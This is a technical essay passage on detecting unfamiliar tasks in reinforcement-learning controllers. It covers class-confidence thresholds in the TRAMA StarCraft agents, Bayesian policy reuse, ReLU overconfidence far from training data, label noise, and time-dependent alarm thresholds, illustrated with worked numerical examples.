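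Handing control to a person or another expert can avoid this loss if the expert is good at both familiar and unfamiliar tasks. But it takes the expert's time, which is why Danesh and colleagues chose thresholds by average reward. In the example, an expert would answer 65 calls for help, 49 of them unnecessary. A person may also need several seconds to understand the situation, and until then the policy has to keep acting or wait safely.

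The controller could also treat an unfamiliar task as the start of a new class. This is a form of continual learning, in which an agent learns a series of tasks without losing its earlier skills. If the agent isn't told which task it has, it must recognize old tasks and detect new ones. *Advancements and Challenges in Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2025) attributes the limited progress in this setting mainly to the difficulty of recognizing when the task has changed. *A Survey of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes several approaches, including networks that reconstruct observations and statistical tests that compare recent and earlier experience.

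*Continual Reinforcement Learning via Autoencoder-Driven Task and New Environment Recognition* (Erden, Gasmi and Faltings, 2025) describes a system that adds a policy for each new environment. Each policy has its own autoencoder, trained on observations from that environment. At the start of an episode, every autoencoder reconstructs the agent's observations. If at least one has an error below its threshold, the system uses the policy whose autoencoder has the smallest error. Otherwise, it trains a new policy and autoencoder. The system uses reconstruction error rather than class confidence, but either could be used to decide whether to reuse a policy or train a new one.

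In separate tests on three grid-world tasks and three Atari games, the method created exactly three policies each time, with no missed tasks and no duplicates. After learning all three grid-world tasks, it earned an average reward of 0.907 on a scale from 0 to 1. A single policy trained on the same tasks in sequence earned 0.324, because learning each new task erased the previous ones. On the Atari games, the method averaged 0.945 and the single policy 0.310. These tests were not demanding, since each used only three tasks and games such as Pong and Breakout look different from the first frame.

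After a false alarm, the system trains and stores another policy for a task it already knows. If it fails to detect a new task, it uses an old policy that may be unable to perform it. Erden and colleagues assume that the new environment stays available until training is finished, which wouldn't be true of a single unusual battle.

Adding a class to TRAMA would require another output in the class predictor and enough battles to train it. Someone could save flagged battles and cluster them later. At the base rate above, 49 of 65 saved battles would be familiar, so the alarm alone wouldn't justify a new class. A tight cluster of the 16 unfamiliar battles, away from the old centroids, would be much better evidence.

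### When doing nothing is unsafe

Doing nothing is a safe response only if the situation stays safe without a new command. In Shinde and colleagues' controller, a rejected command leaves the arm in its previous position. This is harmless if the hand is empty, but if it is holding something hot and the controller rejects the command to open, the hand does not let go. Similarly, a StarCraft unit that stops under fire continues to lose health, and an aircraft on its landing approach keeps moving even if its runway detector produces no output.

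A refusal can be nearly as harmful as an error. With four classes, confidence in the most likely class is always at least 25%. If a refusal is more than 75% as harmful as an error, Chow's threshold falls below that minimum and the rule never refuses. Following even a doubtful prediction is then better than doing nothing, so a low-confidence alarm is useful only if the system has a better response.

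The consequences of waiting and of acting by mistake can also change from moment to moment. An empty prosthetic hand can wait for a clearer signal before it closes. A hand holding a full glass should open only when confidence is high, because opening by mistake would drop the glass. But if the glass starts to slip, waiting two seconds for enough confidence to tighten the grip may be worse than squeezing unnecessarily.

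## Unfamiliar tasks that receive confident predictions

A confidence threshold can detect an unfamiliar task only if confidence drops on that task, and often it doesn't. Na and colleagues' agents made strong predictions in two of the three plotted OOD 1 episodes, and Eddy and colleagues' network gave more than 99.9% confidence to most of the gestures it had never learned. Poor training may be a cause, but even a predictor that followed the rules of probability perfectly could be sure of the wrong task if the right one was missing from its list of tasks.

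### Relative and absolute fit

Suppose an agent knows three tasks and considers them equally likely at the start. For each task it can calculate the likelihood of an episode, which is the probability of the observations if that were the real task. In this invented example, a familiar episode has a likelihood of about 10⁻³ under its own task. A new episode has likelihoods of 10⁻¹², 10⁻¹⁵ and 10⁻¹⁶ under the three tasks. Bayes' rule divides each likelihood by their sum, so the probability of the first task is

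10⁻¹² / (10⁻¹² + 10⁻¹⁵ + 10⁻¹⁶) = 1 / 1.0011 ≈ 99.9%.

This episode is a billion times less likely under the first task than a familiar episode is. That doesn't change the task probabilities, because normalizing cancels any factor the three likelihoods share. If all three were a billion times larger, the episode would look ordinary and the first task would still get 99.9%. Normalizing keeps the relative fit, which is how well each task explains the episode compared with the others, but discards the absolute fit, which the likelihood of 10⁻¹² measures.

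More observations can make the policy more confident in the wrong task. Suppose neither of two known tasks is the real one, but each step is 1.1 times as likely under the first as under the second. If the steps are independent, the first task is 117 times as likely as the second after 50 steps, which gives it a probability of 99.2%. After 100 steps it is almost 14,000 times as likely.

Confidence therefore stays low on an unfamiliar task only if at least two known tasks match it about equally well, or equally badly. For example, a StarCraft team of five Colossi shares two units with each of two trained mixes, while a team of five Zealots shares three units with one trained mix and at most two with any other. A predictor that used only unit counts might be unsure about the Colossi and confident about the Zealots, although neither team occurred in training. This is a guess, since TRAMA's class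 predictor may rely on different features, but a detection test that reported results for each team separately could check it.

### Adding "none of these"

The agent could include a fourth hypothesis, that the task is none of the three. Suppose this has a prior probability of 0.01 and gives the episode a likelihood of 10⁻⁸:

| Hypothesis | Prior | Likelihood | Prior × likelihood | Probability after the episode |
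|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task 1 | 0.33 | 10⁻¹² | 3.3 × 10⁻¹³ | 0.3% |
| Task 2 | 0.33 | 10⁻¹⁵ | 3.3 × 10⁻¹⁶ | below 0.001% |
| Task 3 | 0.33 | 10⁻¹⁶ | 3.3 × 10⁻¹⁷ | below 0.001% |
| None of these | 0.01 | 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻¹⁰ | 99.7% |

On a familiar episode with a likelihood of 10⁻³ under its own task, the same hypothesis would get about one chance in three million.

The remedy works here because someone supplied a suitable prior and likelihood. With a prior of 0.0001, "none of these" would still get a probability of 75%. But with the original prior and a likelihood of 10⁻¹² instead of 10⁻⁸, it would get only 3%. The right likelihood is hard to know because the hypothesis covers every task that isn't on the list. If its probability is spread over all the episodes such tasks could produce, each episode may get too little for the hypothesis to outweigh the known tasks. Concentrating the probability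 on a few kinds of unfamiliar task that someone thought of in advance can make the remedy fail on other kinds.

An absolute-fit test does not require a model of the unknown tasks. It compares the episode's best likelihood with those of familiar episodes and raises an alarm if the episode's likelihood is unusually low. Length also affects likelihood, and a familiar episode four times as long as usual would also have a likelihood of about 10⁻¹². Using the average log-likelihood per step largely corrects for this. A rare event in a familiar task can still cause a false alarm, and an unfamiliar task that produces ordinary observations will pass.

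### Confidence far from the training data

Most neural-network classifiers don't calculate likelihoods, but their confidence also depends only on a comparison between classes. Take a predictor whose logits are linear in its input, with no constant terms, and suppose they are 1, 0.5 and 0 for some input. Multiplying the input by a number multiplies the logits, and the gaps between them, by the same number:

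| Input multiplied by | Logits | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 0.5, 0 | 51% |
| 2 | 2, 1, 0 | 67% |
| 5 | 5, 2.5, 0 | 92% |
| 10 | 10, 5, 0 | 99.3% |

In this example, the maximum logit also rises and the energy falls, so both scores would make the enlarged input look more familiar.

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved a general version of this for ReLU networks. A ReLU, or rectified linear unit, replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. A network built from such units and linear layers divides the space of inputs into finitely many regions with flat sides. Within region l, the logits are

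f(x) = Vˡx + aˡ,

where the matrix Vˡ has one row per class and aˡ is a list of constants. The theorem assumes that no region's matrix has two identical rows. Then, for almost every input x, there is a class k whose probability approaches 1 as the multiplier α grows:

exp(f_k(αx)) / Σ_r exp(f_r(αx)) → 1 as α → ∞.

In the proof, the input moves outward along a straight line. The regions are convex and finite in number, so beyond some point the line stays in a single region, where each logit changes at a constant rate. Since the rows differ, in almost every direction one class's logit has the highest rate, and its lead over the others grows without limit. Dividing the logits by a fixed temperature slows this growth but doesn't prevent it. Hein and colleagues consider the condition on the rows very weak, since a normally trained network would hardly ever violate it.

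The theorem requires inputs that can grow without limit, but image pixels have a fixed range of values. Hein and colleagues therefore also multiplied random-noise images by increasing factors until an image classifier was 99.9% confident. The median factor was 1.5 for a classifier of handwritten digits and between 8 and 28 for three others. Most of the resulting images had pixel values outside the permitted range, but after the researchers moved those values back into it, at least 98.7% of the images still got more than 95% confidence. A limited range therefore doesn't reliably prevent the problem, although few cameras would produce such images.

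The result applies to TRAMA's class predictor only by analogy. StarCraft observations are limited, since maps have edges and units have a maximum health. The predictor's running summary comes from a gated recurrent unit (GRU), which uses smooth functions that level off and normally keeps every number in the summary between −1 and 1. A linear output layer applied to that summary produces logits of limited size, so confidence can't get arbitrarily close to 100%. Confidence can still be very high, because large output weights can turn small differences in the summary into large gaps between logits.

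Some classifiers do become less confident far from their training data. In a radial basis function (RBF) network, each training example's contribution to the logits shrinks rapidly with its distance from the input. Far from all the examples, every logit is close to zero, so each of K classes gets a probability near 1/K. Hein and colleagues also proved this, with an explicit formula for the distance required. They described getting a similar guarantee for a class of neural networks as an important open problem.

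*Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) adds an extra class and proves that, in ReLU networks, this class comes to dominate the original ones as an input moves away from the training data. The guarantee covers inputs very far from that data, and a five-Colossus team may not be far enough away for it to apply.

### Controllers with a library of known tasks

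Bayesian Policy Reuse (BPR) applies Bayes' rule to known tasks directly. Rosman, Hawasly and Ramamoorthy (2015), in *Bayesian Policy Reuse*, gave an agent a library of finished policies and a record of what each tends to produce on each known type of task. On a new task, the agent runs a policy π, observes a signal σ such as the total reward, and updates its belief β in each type τ:

new β(τ) = P(σ | τ, π) β(τ) / Σ_τ′ P(σ | τ′, π) β(τ′).

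It then uses the updated belief to choose the next policy.

The introductory example is a robot golfer that can't measure the distance to the hole. It has trained on holes at 110, 150, 170 and 220 yards and now faces one at 179 yards. Its first shot, with a club that averages 215 yards, goes 35 yards too far. The robot can tell only that the error was between 20 and 50 yards, which best fits the 170-yard hole, so it switches to a club that averages 180 yards. By the third shot, the entropy of its belief has fallen from 1.39, the maximum for four types, to 0.00. The robot is wrongly certain that it is playing a 170-yard hole, but it has chosen the best club for 179 yards.

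A wrong match can therefore be useful if the new task is close enough to a known one. Rosman and colleagues assume it will be, because they treat the known types as spanning the space of possible tasks. If the hole were 300 yards away, the same first club would leave the ball about 85 yards short. Suppose the robot could measure that distance. On the 220-yard hole, the club normally leaves the ball 5 yards short with a standard deviation of 8, so this shot would be 10 standard deviations from what the robot expects there. It would be more than 16 from what the robot expects on the 170-yard hole, and further still on the shorter ones. The robot would therefore put almost all of its belief on 220 yards, although such a shot would practically never happen on that hole. An absolute-fit test would flag the 300-yard hole as unfamiliar but not the 179-yard one, where the first shot was only 1.2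 standard deviations from what the robot would expect at 170. The entropy of the belief would be close to zero in both cases.

Later versions of BPR can add new tasks to the library, but they mostly detect those tasks through poor results. *Identifying and Tracking Switching, Non-Stationary Opponents*, by Hernandez-Leal, Taylor and colleagues, introduces BPR+, which extends the method to opponents that change strategy. BPR+ learns a new model when the agent detects that its current policies are doing badly.

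*Towards Efficient Detection and Optimal Response against Sophisticated Opponents* (Yang, Hao and colleagues, 2018) presents Bayes-ToMoP, an agent that calculates its win rate over a fixed number of recent games and infers that the opponent's strategy is new if the rate falls below a threshold. The threshold should be no higher than the lowest win rate that the agent's best responses achieve against known strategies. The paper also proves that the agent's belief identifies the opponent's strategy with probability one, but only if that strategy is in the agent's library of known strategies.

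The tests of the rule used two games on a 7-by-7 grid: a soccer game with six known opponent strategies and a chase game with 24. After 200 games, the opponent switched to a strategy outside the known set. Bayes-ToMoP and BPR+ quickly detected the change and eventually learned a good response. Bayes-Pepper, a related method that can only choose among known strategies, did not recover.

A longer record of games makes this kind of alarm more accurate but slower. Suppose an agent wins 80% of its games against a known opponent and raises an alarm when its win rate falls below 70%. With a record of 10 games, the chance of a false alarm is 12%. With 50 games it is 3%, but a new opponent can win more games before the alarm goes off. For StarCraft, this method would also require the same unfamiliar team to appear in many battles. It might eventually detect single-type teams, since TRAMA won only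 28% of those battles, but it would have trouble detecting the OOD 1 teams, because TRAMA's win rate for them was close to its rate for familiar teams.

*Efficient Bayesian Policy Reuse with a Scalable Observation Model* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) made BPR faster by updating the belief at every step instead of once per episode. The agent has a model of each known task that predicts the next state, the reward or both. The likelihood of a task is the product of the probabilities its model gave to what happened. In several of the experiments, the models treated prediction errors as normally distributed with a variance of at least 0.1. Suppose the models predict a single number and the variance is exactly 0.1. If one model's squared error on a step is 10 and another's is 12, that step multiplies the odds of the first task over the second by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. The agent can therefore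 become almost certain that it faces the first task rather than the second after one step, even though both squared errors are about a hundred times their expected size.

The agent already has the likelihoods needed for an absolute-fit test, but Liu, Wang and colleagues used them only to compare the known tasks. Their agent classified a task as new if its average return over several episodes was below a preset threshold. A test based on prediction error could raise an alarm during the first episode, before the agent had lost much reward, but it would also flag harmless changes that the return-based test ignores.

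### A robot arm that checks its best guess

In shared autonomy, a person steers a robot while the robot infers the person's goal and helps to reach it. If the goal isn't on its list, the robot may push toward the wrong one. Zurek, Bobu and colleagues (2021), in *Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy*, addressed this by measuring how well each known goal explains the person's movements. The goal θ has a cost function C_θ, such as the total distance from a target along the path. The model assumes that people choose a path ξ with a probability that falls as its cost rises:

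P(ξ | θ, β) ∝ exp(−β C_θ(ξ)).

Here β is not a belief, as it is in BPR, but a measure of how closely the person's movements fit the goal. If β is high, nearly all the probability is on efficient paths. If it is zero, every path is equally likely. Earlier methods usually fixed β at 1, while Zurek and colleagues estimated it separately for each goal. Leaving out a small constant that they added to the denominator, the estimate is

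β̂_θ = tk / (2 × excess cost),

where t is the number of steps so far and k is the number of dimensions in each action. The excess cost is how much more the path will cost than the best possible one, assuming the person takes the best route to θ from now on. Including t in the formula corrects for the fact that people have more opportunities to waste movement on a longer path.

For example, after 10 steps with three-dimensional actions, an excess cost of 5 gives β̂ = 3, and an excess cost of 60 gives β̂ = 0.25. The person's share of control is 1/β̂ for the most likely goal, capped at 1, so the person has one-third of the control in the first case and full control in the second. If β̂ is below a threshold for every known goal, the robot treats the goal as missing from its list and can request demonstrations.

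Zurek and colleagues compared this measure with ordinary goal probabilities on a simulated arm moving directly to an unknown target. The probability of one known goal quickly rose to 1 because the path passed closer to it than to the other known goal. A controller based on that probability would have taken all control away from the user. β̂ stayed low for both known goals, so their method left the user in full control. The demonstration used a single reference path, but it shows the failure from the Bayesian example occurring in a working controller.

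The researchers also ran a study in which 11 people operated the simulated arm by keyboard. In two tasks the robot didn't know, reaching a new target and pouring from a cup, people made smaller errors and pressed fewer keys with the new method than with an older one that gave more help as the arm approached the predicted goal. Before the robot had learned the new tasks, the new method worked about as well as no assistance, as one would expect if it correctly withheld help. When the goal was known, it did no worse than the older method. The researchers caution that the new method could mistake a very clumsy operator pursuing a known goal for someone attempting a new task. A StarCraft detector could make the same mistake if the agents played a familiar battle unusually badly.

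### Remedies for a class predictor

TRAMA already produces two measures of absolute fit. One is its autoencoder's reconstruction error, which may be large when no codebook vector represents a state well. The other is the distance from an episode's embedding to the nearest centroid. K-means assigns every episode to a cluster, however far away, but a detector could flag episodes that lie farther from their nearest centroid than nearly all familiar ones do. For example, if two centroids lay at (0, 0) and (10, 0), an episode at (−20, 0) would clearly be closer to the first but still 20 units from it.

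Agents can't calculate either measure during play, because Na and colleagues built both from the full state of the battle. A central monitor with access to that state could calculate the reconstruction error at every step. The centroid distance also requires a finished episode, because the embedding is a sum over all steps, and the partial sum from an ordinary battle may be far from every centroid. A monitor could instead compare the partial sum with those of familiar battles at the same step.

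To raise an alarm during play, each agent would need a measure based on its own observations. This could come from a second autoencoder trained on local views, similar to the ones Erden and colleagues used to recognize new environments, or from a network that predicts the agent's next observation. Either could miss an unfamiliar team when each agent sees only a small part of it. For example, a Colossus that sees just one other Colossus has a view that could occur in two of the trained mixes, so its observations would look normal until it saw more of the team. A detector could also measure how far the predictor's running summaries are from their typical values for each class. This fails if the predictor has learned to ignore whatever makes the new task different, because the summaries then look familiar too.

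Training on outliers changes the predictor itself. Hein and colleagues filled half of each training batch with noise images and penalized the classifier for being confident about them. A stricter version searched near each noise image for the variation with the highest confidence and penalized that instead. Neither version noticeably reduced accuracy on familiar images. For a classifier of ten kinds of objects and animals, the AUROC of confidence changed as follows:

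| Unfamiliar images | Ordinary training | Trained on noise | Stricter version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 0.827 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| House numbers | 0.850 | 0.978 | 0.981 |
| Classrooms | 0.872 | 0.864 | 0.858 |
| 100 other kinds of objects and animals | 0.856 | 0.850 | 0.852 |

Training on noise made noise easy to detect and helped greatly with house numbers, but it didn't help with the last two sets. The training outliers therefore have to resemble the unfamiliar inputs that the detector will face. Even the stricter version didn't remove the effect in the theorem, since noise images still got 99.9% confidence when they were enlarged enough.

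Better outliers are available for StarCraft. TRAMA trained on only four of the 21 possible teams, so some of the other 17 could serve as examples of a "none of these" class, with the rest kept for testing. Early in a battle, however, an agent's view may fit both trained and outlier teams, so the new class would take probability from the correct class and could cause more false alarms. If the outliers included teams such as one Colossus and four Stalkers, the predictor would also learn to reject teams that TRAMA's agents can often beat.

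The share of outliers in training also acts as a prior. If half the training battles are outliers, a probability of 60% for "none of these" corresponds to odds of 1.5 to 1. If only 1% of battles after deployment are unfamiliar, the same evidence gives odds of 1.5 to 99, or a probability of about 1.5%. This correction assumes that the unfamiliar battles resemble the outliers used in training. The predictor could again be confident in the wrong class for a kind of task that was missing from both the known classes and the outliers.

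## Familiar tasks that receive weak predictions

A 50% threshold might also flag familiar battles, and results from Na and colleagues suggest several reasons. An agent may not have seen enough yet, two trained mixes may look alike, or the class labels may not match the tasks. Only some of these problems go away as the battle continues.

### Too little information at the start

Na and colleagues measured how often the agents' class predictions were right at four points in a battle. The table shows the results after one million and five million training steps. The two problems whose names begin with "re" include Reflected starts.

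| Problem | Training steps | Step 0 | Step 10 | Step 20 | Step 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SurComb3 | 1 million | 84.1% | 85.5% | 86.1% | 88.6% |
| SurComb3 | 5 million | 85.3% | 90.2% | 93.3% | 94.5% |
| SurComb4 | 1 million | 76.6% | 79.1% | 84.8% | 87.6% |
| SurComb4 | 5 million | 92.5% | 93.9% | 96.3% | 95.7% |
| reSurComb3 | 1 million | 98.0% | 99.1% | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| reSurComb3 | 5 million | 96.3% | 95.3% | 96.7% | 97.2% |
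| reSurComb4 | 1 million | 83.8% | 90.0% | 92.0% | 93.4% |
| reSurComb4 | 5 million | 88.6% | 91.3% | 91.7% | 93.0% |

Accuracy was higher at step 30 than at step 0 in every row, although it sometimes dipped in between. Na and colleagues attribute the rise to the extra observations that agents collect. More training usually raised accuracy too, but on reSurComb3 accuracy fell. That drop may mean little, because trained models differed by about seven percentage points at step 0.

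A prediction counts as correct if it matches the battle's cluster label, which may not correspond to a single team mix. Accuracy also differs from confidence. With an alarm threshold of 50%, an agent that assigns 45% probability to the right class and less to every other class would trigger the alarm despite being correct, while an agent that assigns 95% to a wrong class would not.

The accuracy figures limit the number of weak predictions only if the predictor is calibrated. Its average confidence at step 0 on SurComb4 would then equal its accuracy of 92.5%, which is 7.5 points below 100%. A prediction with confidence below 50% is more than 50 points below 100%, so fewer than 15% of predictions could be that weak.

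Even so, false alarms could be common. Suppose 15% of the agents' first views fit two mixes equally well and the rest fit only one. Agents with ambiguous views would be right half the time, which gives the observed accuracy of 92.5%. With a threshold of 55% and five independent agents, at least one agent would be below the threshold at step 0 in 56% of familiar battles. The same reasoning gives 36% at step 30. Agents on a team aren't independent, so the true figures would probably be lower, but a rule that flags a battle when any agent is below the threshold could still flag many familiar battles before the fighting starts.

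### Mixes that become alike

More time doesn't always make the task clearer, because teams that started with different units can look alike after losses. Na and colleagues give the example of a team reduced to one Colossus and two Zealots, which could have started as two Colossi and three Zealots, or as one Colossus, two Stalkers and two Zealots.

An agent that saw the two Stalkers before they died could still tell these mixes apart, because its predictor keeps a running summary of the battle. A weak prediction at this stage suggests that the agent never saw them or that its summary has lost that information. The accuracy measurements don't show how common such predictions are, because they stop at step 30 and a battle can last 200 steps.

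This kind of uncertainty may be harmless. If the remaining enemies are also alike, the same tactics should suit both teams from then on, whichever mix the battle began with. A detector would still count the low confidence as a sign of an unfamiliar task.

### One task split between two classes

With eight classes on SurComb4, TRAMA has two for each mix. Na and colleagues note that this makes the policy less sensitive to mistakes within a pair, since either class points to the right mix. For a detector that uses the highest class probability, however, a split could cause a false alarm. The probabilities below are invented, but the pairs of classes are the ones TRAMA found:

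| Team mix | Classes | Probabilities | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three Stalkers, two Zealots | 4 and 8 | 49% and 47% | 96% |
| One Colossus, two Stalkers, two Zealots | 2 and 3 | 1% and 1% | 2% |
| Two Colossi, three Zealots | 5 and 6 | 1% and 0% | 1% |
| Two Colossi, three Stalkers | 1 and 7 | 1% and 0% | 1% |

The predictor has identified the mix with 96% probability, but its confidence is only 49%, so a 50% threshold would trigger an alarm. Na and colleagues did not report such a false alarm. Whether one occurs depends on how the two classes differ. The predictor can be confident in one of them if they differ in something visible at the start, such as where the enemies stand. If they differ in how the battle later unfolds, the training loss rewards an even split in the opening steps.

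The fix is to add up the probabilities of all classes that belong to the same task and compare the highest sum with the threshold. This requires knowing which classes belong together. Someone could run familiar battles with known mixes and check which mix supplies most of the battles in each cluster. If the mixes are unknown, grouping clusters with nearby centroids might work, but it could also merge two similar mixes.

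Adding up probabilities can also make an unfamiliar task look familiar. If an unfamiliar team gets 35% and 20% for the two classes of one pair, its score rises from 35% to 55% and passes the 50% threshold. The lowest possible score also rises, from 12.5% with eight classes to 25% with four pairs. The threshold should therefore be set using the summed scores of familiar battles.

### Labels that change during training

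When Na and colleagues stopped reusing the old centroids on SurComb4, the labels changed frequently and the class predictor predicted classes almost at random. The agents' return also fell.

Swapping class numbers can greatly reduce confidence. Suppose two mixes swap numbers halfway through the stored battles, so that half the battles with each mix have label 2 and half have label 4. The best prediction for either mix is then 50% for each label. Adding the two probabilities doesn't help, because the sum would cover both mixes. If the numbers of all four classes were thoroughly shuffled, the best prediction would be 25% for each, and a 50% threshold would flag every familiar battle as unfamiliar.

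Even a small share of wrong labels can weaken detection in image classifiers. Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2024), in *A noisy elephant in the room*, trained 396 classifiers with clean or partly wrong labels and tested 20 detection scores on each. With 9% of the labels wrong on a ten-class dataset, the median AUROC fell by more than five points. When the detection score was maximum probability, the best classifier's AUROC was 0.913 with clean labels, 0.852 with 9% wrong and 0.825 with 40% wrong.

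Random labelling errors tended to do more harm than the same number of human ones. The researchers suggest that random errors don't train a network to be less confident about particular images, so it becomes less confident about all of them. A change of cluster numbers in TRAMA would affect whole classes, so it might lower confidence on some mixes but not others.

Maximum probability also separated misclassified familiar images from unfamiliar ones poorly, with a median AUROC of about 0.5, which is chance level. More accurate classifiers did no better. If TRAMA's predictor behaves similarly, the familiar battles it misclassifies will be hard to tell from unfamiliar ones by confidence.

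A model with high accuracy can still give weak predictions on familiar tasks. *When Accuracy Is Not Enough* (Mao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested training methods designed to cope with wrong labels. On a 100-class dataset with a 50% noise rate, six methods had accuracies between 74.6% and 79.3%, but their AUROCs for detecting similar unfamiliar images ranged from 0.478 to 0.774. With one method, wrong training labels reduced the AUROC for separating misclassified images from unfamiliar ones from about 0.71 to 0.50, even though the number of misclassified images fell. The main score was energy, but the methods ranked almost the same with maximum probability.

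### Ambiguity and lack of knowledge

A Stalker that sees only two Zealots may give 50% to each of two trained mixes because its view fits both, and it needs to see more of its team to tell them apart. A Colossus on a team of five Colossi, which never occurred in training, may give the same probabilities because its team partly resembles two trained mixes. Confidence, margin and entropy depend only on the class probabilities, so each score is the same in both cases, and no threshold on any of them can flag the Colossus without also flagging the Stalker.

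Ambiguity between known classes is called aleatoric uncertainty, and lack of knowledge is called epistemic uncertainty. *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes them by whether more training data reduces them. Training on another million familiar battles wouldn't help the Stalker identify which mix it is on, because its view occurs in both. Training on five-Colossus teams would reduce the predictor's epistemic uncertainty about them.

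Mukhoti and colleagues trained image classifiers on handwritten digits, including some with more than one plausible reading, and then showed them pictures of clothing. Entropy separated the clear digits from the ambiguous ones, but the clothing could get any level of entropy. The same picture could get a low value from one network and a high value from another trained on the same data. According to *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* (2021), this happens because a softmax layer can learn where classes overlap, but nothing makes it less confident far from the training data.

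The problem is worse when more familiar inputs are ambiguous. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* reports an AUROC of only around 0.6 for separating unfamiliar photographs from familiar ones that contain several objects and so have more than one correct label. A benchmark with few ambiguous inputs would hide this weakness, as would a StarCraft test limited to moments when each agent could see its whole team.

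One way to separate the two kinds of uncertainty is to train several predictors and measure how much they disagree. The entropy of their average prediction equals their average entropy plus a term for disagreement, called mutual information. In this invented example, two predictors choose between two classes:

| Situation | Predictor 1 | Predictor 2 | Entropy of the average | Average entropy | Disagreement |
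|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous view | 50%, 50% | 50%, 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |
| Unfamiliar team | 100%, 0% | 0%, 100% | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |

The average prediction is 50% for each class in both rows, but the predictors disagree only on the unfamiliar team. Trying this with TRAMA would require training several class predictors on the same cluster labels. The four policies that Na and colleagues trained separately can't be combined directly, because class 2 in one may be class 4 in another.

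Disagreement doesn't directly measure unfamiliarity either. With enough familiar data, all the predictors may learn the same rule and apply it with the same confidence to an unfamiliar team. In a test with three image classes, *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* found that detection based on this kind of uncertainty got worse as the training set grew.

Controllers can also represent both kinds of uncertainty within one network. Shinde and colleagues cite a muscle-signal system that divides uncertainty into vacuity, a lack of evidence for any class, and dissonance, a conflict between classes. *Disentangling Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) separates the two kinds in agents that learn by trial and error. The agents needed less experience to learn when they used epistemic rather than aleatoric uncertainty to choose actions.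 One of the paper's detection tests used an environment made entirely of noise, which is much easier to detect than a new team of known units.

### Waiting before raising an alarm

If low confidence comes from missing information, the simplest remedy is a start-up delay, during which the detector ignores confidence. A 20-step delay on SurComb4 would skip the period in which the finished predictor's accuracy rose from 92.5% to 96.3%. But no correct alarm could then come before step 20. By that point an unfamiliar team may have lost the units that made it unusual, or the predictor may have become confident in a wrong class. A delay would not address similarities that appear after losses, and it may not help with split classes.

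Research on early classification addresses the similar problem of when to name the class of a signal that is still arriving. The simplest rule in the survey *Early Classification of Time Series* (2024) is to wait until the highest class probability passes a threshold. A detector could instead raise an alarm only if no class has passed the threshold by a deadline. A brief dip in confidence after a class had passed would not trigger an alarm, but an unfamiliar team that briefly resembled a trained mix would go undetected for the rest of the battle.

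*Alert* (2025) describes methods that add the expected cost of a wrong classification to the cost of delay and decide when the total is lowest. Suppose a wrong class costs 100 points and each step of waiting costs 0.1. With the SurComb4 accuracies after five million training steps, the totals are:

- 7.5 points at step 0
- 7.1 points at step 10
- 5.7 points at step 20
- 7.3 points at step 30

Step 20 is the best of these four times. If each step of waiting loses 0.3 points instead, the total loss is lowest at step 0. The best delay therefore depends on both how quickly a wrong response does damage and how quickly the agents learn what task they have.

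### Thresholds that change over time

A time-dependent threshold is lower at times when confidence on familiar tasks is usually low, and higher when it is usually high. *SAFE* (2025) and *FailureSpot* (2026) use such thresholds to detect failures in robots that follow written instructions. Their scores measure the risk of failure, but the same calculation would work for confidence in a task class.

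In *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, one group of successful runs gives the average score at each time step. The width of the allowed band depends on how far runs in a second group stray from that average. The band has the usual conformal guarantee on false alarms.

Suppose familiar StarCraft battles have the average confidence shown below, and 95% of the second group never fall more than 25 points below it. The threshold is then the average minus 25 points:

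| Step | Average familiar confidence | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 35% |
| 10 | 80% | 55% |
| 30 | 95% | 70% |

An unfamiliar battle that stays at 60% confidence would never trigger a constant 50% threshold. If the new threshold rises evenly between steps 10 and 30, it passes 60% just before step 17, and the detector raises an alarm then. But an unfamiliar battle that starts at 45% and quickly climbs to 90% would trigger the constant threshold at step 0, while the new threshold might miss it.

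*SAFE* measures the delay as the fraction of a failed run that passes before the first alarm, and counts a run with no alarm as 1. Changing the target false-alarm rate trades accuracy against this delay. Some of its alarms may have come before people judged that the robot had failed. An unfamiliar team's task is unfamiliar from step 0, so there is no time before the problem begins in which to raise an alarm.

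A threshold based on time also fits poorly when familiar battles unfold at different speeds. One team may lose two units by step 20 and another by step 60, so averaging over battles blurs the drop in confidence that follows the losses. A StarCraft detector could instead use a separate average for each number of surviving units. It would then accept lower confidence after losses, when trained mixes are harder to tell apart, without loosening the threshold while the whole team is alive. However, it would be slower to detect unfamiliar teams that lose units early, or would miss them.

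## Changes the class prediction does not register

Some changes to a task make the policy fail without affecting the class probabilities. Suppose a warehouse robot uses the strain on its arm to predict whether it is carrying a light or a heavy box. Oil on the floor doesn't change the strain, so the robot correctly predicts a light box with 98% confidence, just as it would on a dry floor. It then drives at the speed it learned for light boxes and slides into a shelf. Because its confidence is the same on both floors, no confidence threshold can be used to detect the oil.

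### What training leaves out

A class predictor learns whatever separates its training classes, because nothing else reduces its loss. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs in Deep Neural Networks Using an Early-Layer Output* (2019) makes this point about image classifiers. Many detectors use a classifier's features, the numbers it computes just before the logits, but training has shaped these to separate the known classes. The paper's detector uses an earlier layer instead.

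*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* describes a network trained on airplanes, cats and trucks, which did not need to learn what distinguishes a cat from a dog. A detector that measured how far the features of dogs were from familiar ones had an AUROC of only 0.537. This weakness is therefore not limited to confidence, since it also affects features, which hold more information than class probabilities.

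The step from features to probabilities can lose more information. Suppose a predictor has 64 features, four classes and a linear last layer. The probabilities depend only on the differences between the four logits, so at most three independent combinations of the 64 features can affect them. A change in the features that does not alter those combinations does not affect confidence, margin or entropy. The maximum logit and the energy can also depend on one more combination, the overall level of the logits.

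The starting formation never varied in training on SurComb4, so TRAMA's predictor may have learned to ignore the enemies' positions there. Na and colleagues didn't test this.

### Asking for help in CoinRun

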